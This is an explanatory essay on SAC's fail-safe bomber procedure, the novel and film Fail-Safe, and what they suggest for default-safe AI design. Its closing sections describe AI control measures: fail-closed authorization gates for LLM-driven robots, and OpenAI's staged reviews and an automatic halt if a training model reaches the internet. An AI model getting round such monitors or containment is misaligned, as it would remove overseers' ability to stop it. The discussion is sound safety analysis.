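# The fail-safe bomber procedure, the novel Fail-Safe, and default-safe design for AI

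## How Strategic Air Command's fail-safe procedure worked

From 1958, the fail-safe procedure let the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that flew the country's long-range nuclear bombers, send crews toward the Soviet Union at once on a warning that might turn out to be false. The crews had instructions to turn back at a set place on the route, the fail-safe point, unless they received an explicit order to continue, called the go order. The Air Force later renamed the procedure positive control. *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, and its 1964 film adaptation made the procedure famous with a story in which a technical fault sends a group of bombers on to Moscow. Designers of AI systems face a similar choice when they decide what a system should do if it receives no valid authorisation.

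Engineers call a device fail-safe if they have designed it so that a failure leads to the less harmful outcome. In train brakes, for example, air pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. A device can be fail-safe and still fail often. Its designers also have to decide beforehand which outcome is less harmful, and for a bomber force in 1958 that decision took some thought.

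### Bombers on the ground

For its first ten years, SAC flew from bases that no enemy could easily reach. Soviet thermonuclear weapons and long-range bombers changed that in the mid-1950s. A single bomb could wreck many parked aircraft. *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a study by RAND, a research institute under contract to the Air Force, estimated that bombs would hit SAC's bases an average of 45 minutes after a raid first crossed the planned radar boundary. RAND's analysts expected half of SAC's thirty bases to have inadequate warning in 1957, even on optimistic assumptions about the radars.

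Strategic Air Command kept an alert force of bombers and tankers, with their weapons loaded and their crews close by, that could take off within fifteen minutes. According to the command's own history, *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), ground alert began on 1 October 1957. The share of aircraft on alert rose from 11 per cent that year to 20 per cent in 1959, and reached the original goal of one-third in 1960.

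Fifteen minutes was fast enough only if someone ordered the take-off promptly, and the evidence for doing so was poor. Air defence staff judged raids partly by counting unidentified aircraft on a display board, which often gave false alarms. A national air-raid alert would probably come too late. Alerts disrupted civilian life so much that commanders could declare them only on clear evidence, and RAND thought commanders were unlikely to have such evidence before the bombs fell in a well-planned attack. SAC therefore had to act on doubtful warnings, some of which would be false.

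RAND's solution was to separate the steps that prepare for a war from the steps that start one. Readying crews and getting aircraft into the air only prepared for a war, so SAC could do either by mistake without starting one. Firing a missile or sending bombers beyond recall could not be undone. Launching fully armed bombers counted as preparation only if they followed what RAND called "a fail-safe return procedure," which required them to return home after reaching a set point unless they received an order to continue.

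That definition came about eighteen months before the Air Force ordered SAC to use the procedure, but it doesn't show who thought of the idea. RAND's analysts defined the term almost in passing, without presenting it as their invention, and the Air Force's Chief of Staff later said the Air Force had developed the concept.

### From warning to turn-back

General Thomas White, the U.S. Air Force's Chief of Staff, described the procedure in *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a top-secret paper to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. The State Department has since published it. White complained of marginal early warning, slow decisions and a lack of authority to launch the alert force. He reported that on 1 March 1958 he had instructed SAC's commander to launch the force automatically in a "defense emergency", under the fail-safe concept. Crews would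 learn where to turn back at a briefing before take-off, so they would need no radio message to return.

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described the procedure to the public in 1958. It began when radar picked up an object that nobody could identify, perhaps on the DEW Line, a chain of stations across Alaska and northern Canada. SAC then declared an alert. In an underground command post near Omaha, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, or a deputy picked one of scores of prepared war plans and sent the order to any or all of some seventy bases. Crews took off toward their targets without knowing whether this was a test or a war. They flew toward a fail-safe point outside enemy territory, which changed from mission to mission. Meanwhile, staff on the ground had time to identify the object, and Time expected that a recall would nearly always reach the bombers before they got to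 the fail-safe point.

A crew that reached the fail-safe point without receiving a go order turned back. A crew that received one had to authenticate it by checking that it came from someone entitled to give it. Time listed a check with base command, cross-checks on the message and the radio frequency to rule out a decoy, and then a confirming order. Normally only the President could authorise the attack, and Power would relay the decision, but a group of senior officials in Washington could act if the President was out of action. In a later article attacking the novel, Time added that every pilot needed a spoken order, so a squadron could not just follow its leader past the point. After authenticating the order, a crew went on to attack. Time said SAC could still recall the crew at any moment before the bombs dropped, but that claim is open to dispute.

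Time was answering Soviet charges that SAC's flights endangered the world, and it repeated without comment the view of General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that fail-safe was foolproof. Some of its details are doubtful too. It reported that SAC "constantly scrambles on real and test alerts". In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), however, Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist who had worked for years on the vulnerability of SAC's bases, accepted the official statement that SAC had sent bombers toward Russia only in planned exercises. On either account, no false alarm had yet sent a bomber past its fail-safe point.

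White thought the method suited bombers but not missiles. He expected the early-warning radars of the missile age to pick up false targets, and SAC could not recall a missile fired in response to a false alarm. A bomber takes hours to reach the Soviet Union, and sending it does not commit anyone to war until it passes the fail-safe point. The procedure depends on this delay and, in Wohlstetter's words, "extends the period for final commitment".

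White went further and told the Joint Chiefs that such a launch would put part of the force in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. That was too strong, because a Soviet radar operator would have seen bombers coming without being able to tell that the crews were following a turn-back rule. Wohlstetter himself asked who could tell the final destination of a fail-safe flight.

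### Why silence meant return

The choice of default matters because radio links fail. White reported that the go order had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft in recent tests, and he expected to approach 100 per cent soon. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a later official history, describes a trial code-named NOAHS ARK, which ran from 15 November 1957 to 15 January 1958. Crews flew twelve general routes and tried to pick up a go code, relayed from headquarters through ground radio stations, before they reached the fail-safe point. Of 65 missions, 50 succeeded, or 77 per cent. SAC blamed most of the trouble on poor briefing of crews and deficiencies in the supporting ground facilities. Neither source explains the gap between the two figures, but they need not conflict, because one mission could include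 several aircraft and White may also have been counting other tests.

By White's figure, if SAC launched 100 bombers in a real war, about 95 would hear the go order and about 5 would wrongly turn back. Under the opposite rule, bombers would attack unless they received a recall order. With an equally reliable radio link, about 95 would come home after a false alarm and about 5 would go on to attack a country that had done nothing. The chance that all 100 would return is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent.

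| Rule for the crews | Real attack | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Return unless ordered to go on | About 95 attack, about 5 turn back | All 100 return, if no false order reaches them |
| Attack unless recalled | All 100 attack | About 95 return, about 5 attack |

Under either rule, about five crews miss their orders because of radio failure. Under SAC's rule they turn back and a retaliatory strike is slightly smaller, while under the opposite rule they fly on and could start a war. Wohlstetter made the same comparison without the arithmetic, and called starting a war this way "perhaps the worst" of the many poor ways to begin one.

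A rule that bombers attack unless recalled would have been dangerous even with better radios. If each radio link worked 99.9 per cent of the time, there would be nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one of 100 bombers would miss its recall. Over ten false alarms, that chance would rise to about 63 per cent. This is why Wohlstetter warned that, with hundreds of aircraft and repeated false alarms, the probability of accidental war "would rapidly approach certainty".

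These probabilities assume that each aircraft's link fails independently, but real failures often share a cause. Wainstein and colleagues point out that nuclear explosions might black out the high-frequency radio that SAC came to rely on, and that its transmitters were unprotected and at fixed sites. Suppose, at the extreme, that all 100 bombers attack unless recalled and depend on one link that fails 5 per cent of the time. A false alarm would still produce an average of five mistaken attackers, but with a 95 per cent chance that every bomber returns home and a 5 per cent chance that all 100 reach their targets.

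SAC's own rule was also vulnerable to shared failures. Wohlstetter expected a communications failure during a real attack to turn back only a small percentage of the force. That holds if only a few scattered links fail, but an enemy who destroyed or jammed the transmitters early enough could have sent most of the bombers home.

### Missed orders and false orders

The turn-back rule makes a missed go order, meaning a genuine order that does not reach the crew, relatively harmless. It gives no protection against a false order, which nobody properly gave but the crew accepts as genuine, because the rule applies only when the crew receives no order. In the novel, a faulty machine sends a false go order, and the bombers fly on.

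Authentication has to screen out false go orders, but each added check also makes crews more likely to miss a genuine one, because a code can be garbled or a confirming message can fail to arrive. SAC's default made this risk easier to accept, since a crew that wrongly rejected a go order would only fly home.

The procedure also relied on crews to follow the turn-back rule, because nothing in the aircraft enforced it. Former B-52 pilot Don Clawson wrote that no electronic interlock stopped a crew from arming and dropping its weapons (cited in Burr, 2010).

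Writers on nuclear command call this problem the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. Most measures that help meet one requirement make the other harder to meet. Wohlstetter described the conflict without using the label, writing that warning, decision and communication would all be "very much easier" if planners did not have to both deter a deliberate attack and reduce the chance of an accidental one. SAC could have avoided mistaken launches by holding its bombers on the ground until the evidence of an attack was beyond doubt, but that would have left them exposed to a first strike. Sending them to attack unless recalled would have protected SAC's ability to retaliate but risked an accidental war. The fail-safe rule gave SAC much of the protection it needed against both dangers, though some bombers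 would still have turned back in a real war and a false order could still have got through.

### Head Start and the airborne alert crashes

Soviet missiles threatened to cut the warning time to minutes, less than even the alert force needed to take off. Power's remedy was airborne alert, which meant keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times. SAC first tried it in an exercise called Head Start at Loring Air Force Base in Maine, from 15 September to 15 December 1958. B-52s flew continuously over Canada and Greenland and refuelled in the air. Crews received regular radio messages under the name Foxtrot, most of which required no answer. A different version of the message would have committed them to combat. As Burr describes it, this was positive control, except that a crew that heard no go order stayed on its patrol route instead of turning for home.

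Head Start was also the first exercise with high-yield "sealed-pit" bombs. Earlier bombs needed someone to insert the nuclear components, but these were ready for use from the start. They had features to reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, but a crash could still set off the conventional explosive inside and scatter radioactive material, so John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the trial confined to one base. One B-52 had caught fire at Loring in June, and another crashed near the base in early September. President Eisenhower did not allow the Head Start bombers to carry nuclear weapons until mid-October, a month into the exercise.

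In a film, the Air Force called the trial a conclusive success, but its leaders were less sure and sent SAC's original report back for rewriting. Even the final version did not settle how much constant flying would wear down the B-52s. A second trial kept five bombers in the air at a time from March to June 1959, and by 1961 SAC had flown more than 6,000 airborne alert sorties, according to Strategic Air Command. The operation later became known as Chrome Dome.

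On 17 January 1966, a B-52 on one of these missions approached its tanker slightly too fast while trying to refuel over Spain. The tanker's boom struck the bomber, and the bomber's left wing snapped off. Three of its four nuclear weapons came down with the wreckage near the village of Palomares. The fourth fell into the sea, and the Air Force nearly failed to recover it. More than 1,600 Air Force personnel worked on the cleanup, according to *The Perils of Chrome Dome* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

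Two years later, in January 1968, another armed B-52 crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland and spread radioactive debris on Danish territory. Cleanup teams shipped the contaminated ice and wreckage to the United States. Within days of the crash, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered nuclear weapons off the airborne alert aircraft. The government later cut back the flights and then suspended them, according to *The Broken Arrow Project*.

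Neither crew had received a go order. The turn-back rule could keep a bomber from starting a war by mistake, but it did not protect against the ordinary hazards of flying, which armed aircraft on airborne alert faced every day.

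## How the novel and film make the procedure fail, and whether it could have happened

Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, both professors of political science, developed their novel from a short story Wheeler had published in 1959. The novel appeared in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, as a serial in the Saturday Evening Post and as a book. It had sold 280,000 copies when Time magazine attacked it. Sidney Lumet's film, with Henry Fonda as the President, followed in October 1964.

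In both versions, every group of bombers except one comes home after a false alarm. A technical fault gives the remaining group a false go order, and every attempt to correct the mistake fails.

### From an off-course airliner to Moscow

The novel takes place in 1967. American radar picks up an unidentified aircraft and then loses it, so SAC sends its bombers to their fail-safe points. The aircraft turns out to be an airliner that has strayed off course. SAC orders the bombers home, and most turn back.

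But at the height of the alert, a capacitor blows in one of six "fail-safe machines" at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. The fault lights a red lamp and displays a code on a box in the cockpit of Colonel Grady, who leads a group of six aircraft. The crew takes this as a go order, so the turn-back rule no longer applies.

Grady and his co-pilot check the code against the secret codes they carry, and it matches. Authentication fails here because a match shows only that the message came from SAC's equipment, not that anyone told the equipment to send it.

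Grady then tries to check the order with Omaha by radio, which could have exposed the error, but Soviet jamming keeps him from hearing the reply. He takes the jammed radio, together with the go order, as a sign of war and sets course for Moscow.

As the bombers approach Moscow, the President gets through to Grady and tells him that there is no war. Grady ignores the recall order because his training has taught him to regard one that comes so late as a Soviet trick.

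Other attempts to stop the bombers also fail. American fighters run out of fuel chasing them. SAC's officers then help the Soviets try to shoot down the group, and advise the Soviet air defence commander to ignore one aircraft because it carries only decoys and jamming equipment. He distrusts the advice and sends fighters after that aircraft, which helps Grady's bomber get through. Grady's bomber destroys Moscow, and the President has an American bomber destroy New York in exchange to prevent a wider war.

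The film changes little of this. The unidentified aircraft appears over Hudson Bay, and the false order comes from a malfunctioning transmitter, according to the Criterion Collection's essay *Fail Safe*. The Soviets stop their jamming as Grady nears Moscow, and his wife begs him over the radio to turn back, a scene the screenwriter Walter Bernstein invented. Grady suspects this is a trick too. In the last telephone call, the Soviet premier says that no human being did wrong, and the President replies, "We let our machines get out of hand." Grady follows his training throughout both versions, so a more obedient pilot would not have saved Moscow.

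### Time's objections

According to Time, SAC had no fail-safe machines, and its bombers had no such box in the cockpit. Real bombers would have flown singly to separate fail-safe points and arrived at different times, whereas in the novel six aircraft arrive together and follow a leader. Each pilot would have received a separate spoken order, so a faulty lamp in one cockpit could have misled at most one crew.

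Time also called the plot "a complete reversal of the actual fail-safe principle", because real bombers would go home if communications failed. This misdescribes how the attack starts. Grady's group acts on a false go order, which the turn-back rule never covered.

The charge does fit the radio check. Time reported in 1958 that a crew with a go order still needed a confirming order before it could attack. If that was accurate, jamming would have made Grady turn back. Burdick and Wheeler reversed the default at this one step, and their plot depends on that change.

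SAC headquarters did once treat silence as a possible sign of war. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, it lost contact with the Air Defense Command in Colorado and with the radars that watched for Soviet missiles. The break lasted slightly more than four minutes, according to the press report *4-Minute Nightmare*. General Power had already ordered the alert force to prepare, and his staff let the bombers keep moving to the runways after contact returned. Twelve and a half minutes after his first order, half of SAC's bombers were waiting to take off.

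This response was milder than Grady's, because Power's staff took the silence as a reason to get ready, not as permission to attack. They were also at headquarters, where officers could look for other evidence, such as intelligence reports of Soviet preparations, and there was none. A crew near its fail-safe point would have had much less information to judge by.

### Do "the laws of probability" make the accident certain?

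Burdick and Wheeler introduced the novel as a "true" story. They conceded that the accident might not happen as they described, but wrote that "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur."

The reasoning is that any risk, however small, becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough. The smaller the risk, the more repetitions this requires. Suppose that each alert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a mistaken attack, an invented figure, since nobody had measured the real one. In the film, alerts happen about six times a month, or about 720 times in ten years. The chance that all 720 end safely is 0.9999^720, or about 93 per cent, so the risk of at least one mistaken attack is about 7 per cent. At the same rate, the risk would reach 50 per cent after about 96 years.

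Changing the invented figure changes the answer completely:

| Chance of a mistaken attack per alert | Risk over 720 alerts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 0.1% |

SAC could not have known from a clean record which row it was in. Even 720 consecutive safe alerts would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a chance of failure above about 1 in 240 per alert.

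The risk approaches certainty if alerts continue indefinitely and the chance per alert never falls below some fixed level. It can stay below certainty if safety keeps improving. If SAC had started with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per alert and halved it every ten years, the risk over all future time would have been only about 13 per cent. With slower improvement, the small risks might still have added up to near certainty.

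Burdick and Wheeler expected the chance to rise because, they wrote, the probability of accidental war grows with the complexity of the people and machines in the defence system. Goldstein and Miller argue similarly in *Accidental War* that if a country has to multiply and scatter its weapons and keep them constantly ready, nobody can fit each one with a mechanism that locks it until use, so the probability of accidental war multiplies too. More equipment creates more ways to fail, but some of the added equipment and rules are checks. SAC's authentication steps, for example, made its procedure both more complex and harder to set off by mistake. Complexity alone therefore doesn't show whether the chance per alert is rising or falling.

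A mistaken attack also doesn't have to become a general war. *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that accidents can trigger decisions but only decisions cause war, so governments should work on constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents. The novel's ending fits this view. The accident destroys Moscow, and the two leaders decide not to fight a war over it, which the American president secures by having New York bombed.

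The preface therefore claimed much more than probability theory can support. In *Nuclear Holocausts*, Paul Brians, a scholar of nuclear fiction, defended the novel on other grounds. He accepted that the novelists' detailed criticisms of defence equipment "can be and have been answered", and thought any particular accidental war extremely unlikely. But he read such novels mainly as metaphors, and found it horrifying that an accidental war was possible at all.

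### Hook, Brustein and the Air Force's unreleased film

Sidney Hook, a philosopher at New York University, judged the novel by its claim to be true. He called it "intellectually scandalous" in a New Leader review and said it exaggerated the risks of defending freedom. He expanded the review into a booklet, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. In February 1964 the critic Robert Brustein mocked the booklet in the New York Review of Books, while reviewing *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's comedy about a mad general who sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. Brustein found it embarrassing that anyone would write eighty-odd pages of technical argument against a trashy bestseller.

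The quarrel continued in the letters pages. In a March exchange with Brustein, Kenneth Stern, a colleague of Hook's, wrote that the booklet corrected a harmful belief. He said readers of the novel might think a bomber could start a war because the United States lacked a precaution that it in fact had. Brustein replied that such a trivial novel should not have provoked any criticism. Hook (1964) answered in April that his text was fewer than 27 small pages long, and that it deserved to exist because *Fail-Safe* "claimed to be not fantasy but sober 'truth'" and had greatly affected its readers.

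Brustein's final reply appeared beneath a letter from Josephson, Pickard and other readers at Columbia University, who had complained about his tone. He apologised for getting the length wrong, but insisted that nobody except Hook had taken the novel's claims seriously. He also quoted, and thought absurd, Hook's prediction that the novel might spread hysteria, weaken American defences and so embolden the Communists in disarmament talks.

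Hook was right that a book sold as true invites checking. Brustein was wrong that nobody else took the book seriously, since Time had attacked its accuracy at length. But the precaution Stern mentioned was presumably the turn-back rule, and having a rule does not show that every crew would follow it.

The Air Force also took the stories seriously. It refused to help Lumet, and his film ends with a notice giving the official position that safeguards made such events impossible. In 1963 and 1964 the Air Force produced its own film, "SAC Command Post", apparently to answer *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*. The narrator shows viewers the underground headquarters and its Gold Phone, which would relay the President's orders. He explains the turn-back rule and adds that crew members must act together, starting with authenticating the order, before they can drop a bomb.

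Burr, who put the film online in 2010, found no evidence that the Air Force had ever shown it. He suggests that officials may have thought a film about SAC's readiness for nuclear war would be unhelpful while President Johnson was seeking calmer relations with Moscow. He also warns that the film leaves out real problems, including that bomber crews could decide on their own to use their weapons. The film also doesn't mention the secret arrangements, begun under President Eisenhower, that gave others advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. It is therefore better evidence of what the Air Force wanted the public to believe than of how crews would have behaved.

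### What Ellsberg heard at Pacific bases

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, toured American bases and ships in 1959 and 1960 and asked officers how they would carry out nuclear orders. His best-known stories about crews involve tactical aircraft in the Pacific, which were not part of SAC's bomber force.

Perkovich (2018), reviewing Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, describes what Ellsberg found at Kadena Air Base on Okinawa. During practice alerts, pilots ran to their aircraft and started the engines, but they never took off with their nuclear bombs, because a crash could have scattered radioactive material. Ellsberg concluded that a real take-off order would almost certainly convince the pilots that war had begun, and that they might then press on even without an order to attack. Atmospheric conditions often interrupted radio contact for long periods,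 so the pilots might not have learned that an alarm was false.

At Kunsan in South Korea, Ellsberg met a major who commanded ten single-seat aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major had orders not to launch them under positive control, because the base was too close to enemy territory. He said he would launch them anyway if he thought they were in danger, since he had a duty to protect his men. Ellsberg asked what the pilots would do if they then heard nothing. The major answered, "oh, I think they'd come back. Most of them," as Ellsberg recalled in an interview with The Real News Network.

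The major added that if one pilot broke away and attacked a target, "they might as well all go." Perkovich reports this as a prediction that the others would follow. In Ellsberg's own account it sounds more like approval, which is worse because the major was in charge of the pilots' training and discipline.

Ellsberg's evidence has limits. He had copied his notes on nuclear planning and given them to his brother to hide, but a flood swept them away, so he was recalling conversations from more than half a century earlier. His claim about the Kadena pilots was also his own inference about how they would think.

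This applies only partly to SAC. SAC's crews did fly with nuclear weapons on airborne alert, and Time reported that crews on the ground often scrambled without knowing whether the alert was a test. An armed take-off would therefore have shocked them less. But the more general problem still applied, because a crew might, like Grady, judge from its circumstances that war had begun and give that judgement more weight than a rule to return home.

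### Could SAC recall an attack?

Ellsberg told The Real News Network that neither SAC nor forces in the Pacific had any way to send an authenticated stop order once a go order had gone out. The stated reason was that the Soviets might learn the code and use it to halt a real attack. Air Force officers privately gave him another reason, which was that the President might lose his nerve or accept a Soviet surrender during the hours it took bombers to reach the Soviet Union.

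If Ellsberg was right, one of the strangest features of these stories was accurate. He and his superior at the Pentagon were so surprised to find it in *Dr. Strangelove* that they called the film a documentary. Kubrick had adapted the film from *Red Alert*, a 1958 novel by Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer. Ellsberg traced the detail to George and took it as a sign that British bombers had the same rule.

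In 1958 Time had reported the opposite, that SAC could reverse the order and call its aircraft home "all the way to bomb-drop point". The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. SAC could certainly have broadcast a recall, but Time did not explain how a crew would authenticate it. Without a way to do so, a well-trained crew might have rejected a genuine recall as a trick, as Grady does.

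Declassified documents don't show whether SAC could stop a crew that had already received a go order. A 1958 U.S. Air Force memorandum describes how crews would get a go order but contains nothing about cancelling one. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, describes bombers circling at their fail-safe points until they received orders either to attack or to return. Those orders to return would have reached crews that had not yet received a go order.

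A checklist that a SAC wing in Kansas used in September 1964 comes closest to evidence of a terminate order. It lists the coded messages for nuclear war under the name Red Dot. Red Dot 1 sent the alert bombers to their control points, and Red Dot 4 ordered them on to their targets. Red Dot 7 was titled "Strike Execution Big Jump", and the National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019) suggests that it "may have been a terminate order". This is a guess, and the message's title sounds more like an order to attack. Even if the guess is right, SAC could have added the message after Ellsberg's visits.

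How much depended on authentication turns on whether SAC could recall bombers after a go order. If SAC could send a recall order that crews would trust, it had hours to correct a false go order. Otherwise, once a crew accepted a false order, the United States could have stopped it only by shooting down its bomber or helping the Soviets to do so.

A crew could have attacked without even a false order, because the bombers had no electronic interlock to stop them. Don Clawson, the former B-52 pilot, pointed this out in his 2003 memoir to correct *Dr. Strangelove* and other films that showed one. In the passage, which Burr quotes, Clawson was amazed in hindsight that so much had rested on the crews' integrity alone. Ellsberg also said that the weapons had no locks at the time. Clawson's statement is more useful here because he flew the aircraft and was writing about SAC's own bombers.

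Time was probably right that no blown condenser could have sent SAC's bombers to Moscow. But a crew that wrongly believed war had begun, because of a mistaken message or its own reading of events, had the physical means to attack, though no SAC crew ever did.

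## How the bomber case is applied to AI systems

Few writers on AI cite the fail-safe procedure or the novel. They often draw on nuclear history, but usually on other parts, such as the Manhattan Project, arms-control treaties and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear past, and mentions neither SAC's bombers nor *Fail-Safe*. Its closest parallel is a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", named after the coded devices that someone must activate before a nuclear weapon can fire.

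This is only weak evidence that nobody has made the comparison. Hatz searched English-language work for phrases such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" alongside "artificial intelligence". That search could easily have missed an engineer's paper about shutting down software that mentioned positive control.

Critics of nuclear comparisons say the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military hardware, and governments controlled them from the start. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that many comparisons do not need a close match, because a nuclear precedent can supply concepts, serve as a warning against a policy that failed, or make an ambitious proposal easier to discuss.

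By that standard, the bomber case is most useful for its concepts. The difference between a missed order and a false order applies to any machine that waits for permission. The case can't show how likely an AI system is to fail, because SAC ran one procedure in one confrontation. Hatz reports other scholars' warnings that a single case is a poor basis for general rules and that history offers no direct way to see what would have happened otherwise. Here, we can't observe what would have happened in the 1960s if the bombers had been set to attack unless recalled.

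Film scholarship comes closer to present worries about AI, though it concerns 1960s computers. The online essay *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)* treats Lumet's film mainly as a criticism of how quickly and automatically military computers act. The film's characters complain repeatedly that the machines work too fast for people to check. The essay calls this ironic because engineers of the period judged computers mainly by their speed, which air defence needed as its data grew more complex. It also treats the pilots as part of the faulty machinery because they are trained to carry out the attack plan like a program, even when their families plead with them.

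The film's plot is a better warning about obedient systems that nobody can recall than about systems too fast for people to keep up with. The false go order arrives in an instant, but the flight to Moscow gives people time to discover the mistake. They fail to stop the attack because Grady no longer accepts any correction.

### AI in nuclear command and the campaign for fail-safe reviews

Writers on AI in nuclear command study the modern successors of SAC's procedures. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, in which Wohlstetter analysed the fail-safe procedure. It cites the paper for a different point, that the threat of mutual destruction gave both superpowers a reason to make accidental war less likely.

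Their main argument is that the more a government fears an enemy could destroy its nuclear forces before they retaliate, the more attractive it will find automation, including risky kinds. In the 1950s, a similar fear of losing its bombers on the ground led SAC to plan launches on doubtful warnings.

Horowitz and colleagues also worried about automation bias, which is people's tendency to defer to a machine over their own judgement, and that someone might hack uncrewed nuclear aircraft. But they thought automation could also help by getting launch orders through damaged communications and giving leaders more time to decide. In SAC's case, better communications would mean fewer missed orders, while a hacked aircraft could be acting on a false order.

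In 2019 they judged machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and they expected cautious governments to adopt it slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, reported that nuclear uses of AI were still "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although it was also bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp welcomed China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and called it a first step.

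Such an agreement does not remove automation bias. A president could keep sole authority over the go order and still send it because a computer had misread a radar signal.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, wants governments to look for weaknesses of this kind before they cause an accident. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes a fail-safe review as a periodic, comprehensive examination of a country's nuclear weapon systems, meant to strengthen protection against accidental or unauthorised use. A country can review its own weapons without negotiating with anyone. In 2022, NTI worked with Congress to require a review in the United States. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. Since 2023, NTI and its partners have also held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan.

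In 2026 NTI extended the argument to AI. It warned that countries were already bringing AI into nuclear systems without the safeguards needed to understand and manage the consequences, and it called for every nuclear-armed country to conduct new reviews that take AI into account. The warning is more urgent than Scharre and Depp's account of the Pentagon, but the two are compatible because NTI is concerned with all nuclear-armed states, and slow adoption gives a government time to correct a design before depending on it.

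NTI does not mention SAC's bombers or the novel, and it uses "fail-safe" more broadly than SAC did. Its examples are permissive action links, switches that prevent a detonation even if other safety steps fail, and the rule that no single person can launch or detonate a weapon. None of these requires a crew to turn back, but a permissive action link does address the weakness Don Clawson described in SAC's bombers, because a crew without the code cannot fire its weapon, whatever it believes about the war.

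### Fail-safe defaults in computer security

Computer security has a version of the turn-back rule. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" as a design principle and credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Under this principle, a computer denies access unless a rule permits it.

Suppose a hospital's computer loses its list of staff who may read patients' files. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, nobody can open a file until someone restores the list. If the hospital had instead kept a list of people to block, losing it would let everybody open the files.

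Saltzer and Schroeder's principle concerns computer access, but it has the same structure as SAC's turn-back rule. They also pointed out that wrongly refused access is easier to find than wrongly granted access, because a legitimate user who is refused will soon report the fault, while access granted by mistake may continue unnoticed.

SAC's exercises were limited in a similar way. The NOAHS ARK trial exposed problems with missed orders, but an exercise that sends only genuine orders does not test whether a crew would accept a false one.

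### A robot that needs permission for every action

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) applies this kind of default-safe design to robots controlled by a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The model proposes each action, and a separate program called a gate compares it with a mission that an authorised operator has digitally signed. The robot can act only if the action passes this gate and a second one that checks whether it is physically safe.

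AuthGuard-R is fail-closed, so it refuses an action whenever the authorisation check fails or returns no result. It refuses if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, a detail is missing, the information about the robot's situation is out of date, or the checking program has an error. It gives a reason for the refusal and may prompt the operator to clarify the mission or sign a new one.

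Chepuri and Srivastava warn against letting the robot's controller carry out the language model's proposal if the gate crashes. They therefore make the gate a compulsory step between the model and the motors. Grady's crew in *Fail-Safe* has no such step and flies on without confirming its order.

The drawback is that a robot may stop work when its mission is still valid. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to a nurses' station by 14:30. If the gate's clock failed, the gate could not check whether the mission had expired, and the medicine would not arrive. This resembles a missed go order, where the instruction is genuine but the machine cannot act on it.

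Refusing to act can also do more harm than acting. A robot arm that freezes while pressing on someone does more damage than one that lets go. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore suggest authorising a small set of emergency actions in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. These actions have their own policy with narrow conditions for use, because the robot may take them without fresh permission.

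The bombers needed a similar exception because they couldn't stop in mid-air, so their default also had to be an action. The airborne alert crashes showed that even a default can cause harm.

AuthGuard-R is a preliminary prototype. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet connected it to a full simulator or a robot's control software. Doing so would give a better idea of how often faults in the gate, clock or network would interrupt useful work.

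### OpenAI's reviews and halt order

A robot under AuthGuard-R needs the equivalent of a go order for everything it does. Other AI systems run until they are stopped. For example, a company may start a training job and let it continue unless an engineer or a monitoring program intervenes. SAC's bombers would have been more dangerous under this second arrangement, in which they would have gone ahead unless recalled. OpenAI uses both arrangements for its most advanced models.

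OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers three stages of a model's life: research, use by the company's own staff, and release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to wider use. Passing this review acts as the go order, because a model that has not passed stays at its current stage.

During research, OpenAI trains its models in an environment with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI's division of its safety measures into three stages resembles RAND's distinction between preparing for a war and starting one, in that training counts as preparation only while the model stays contained.

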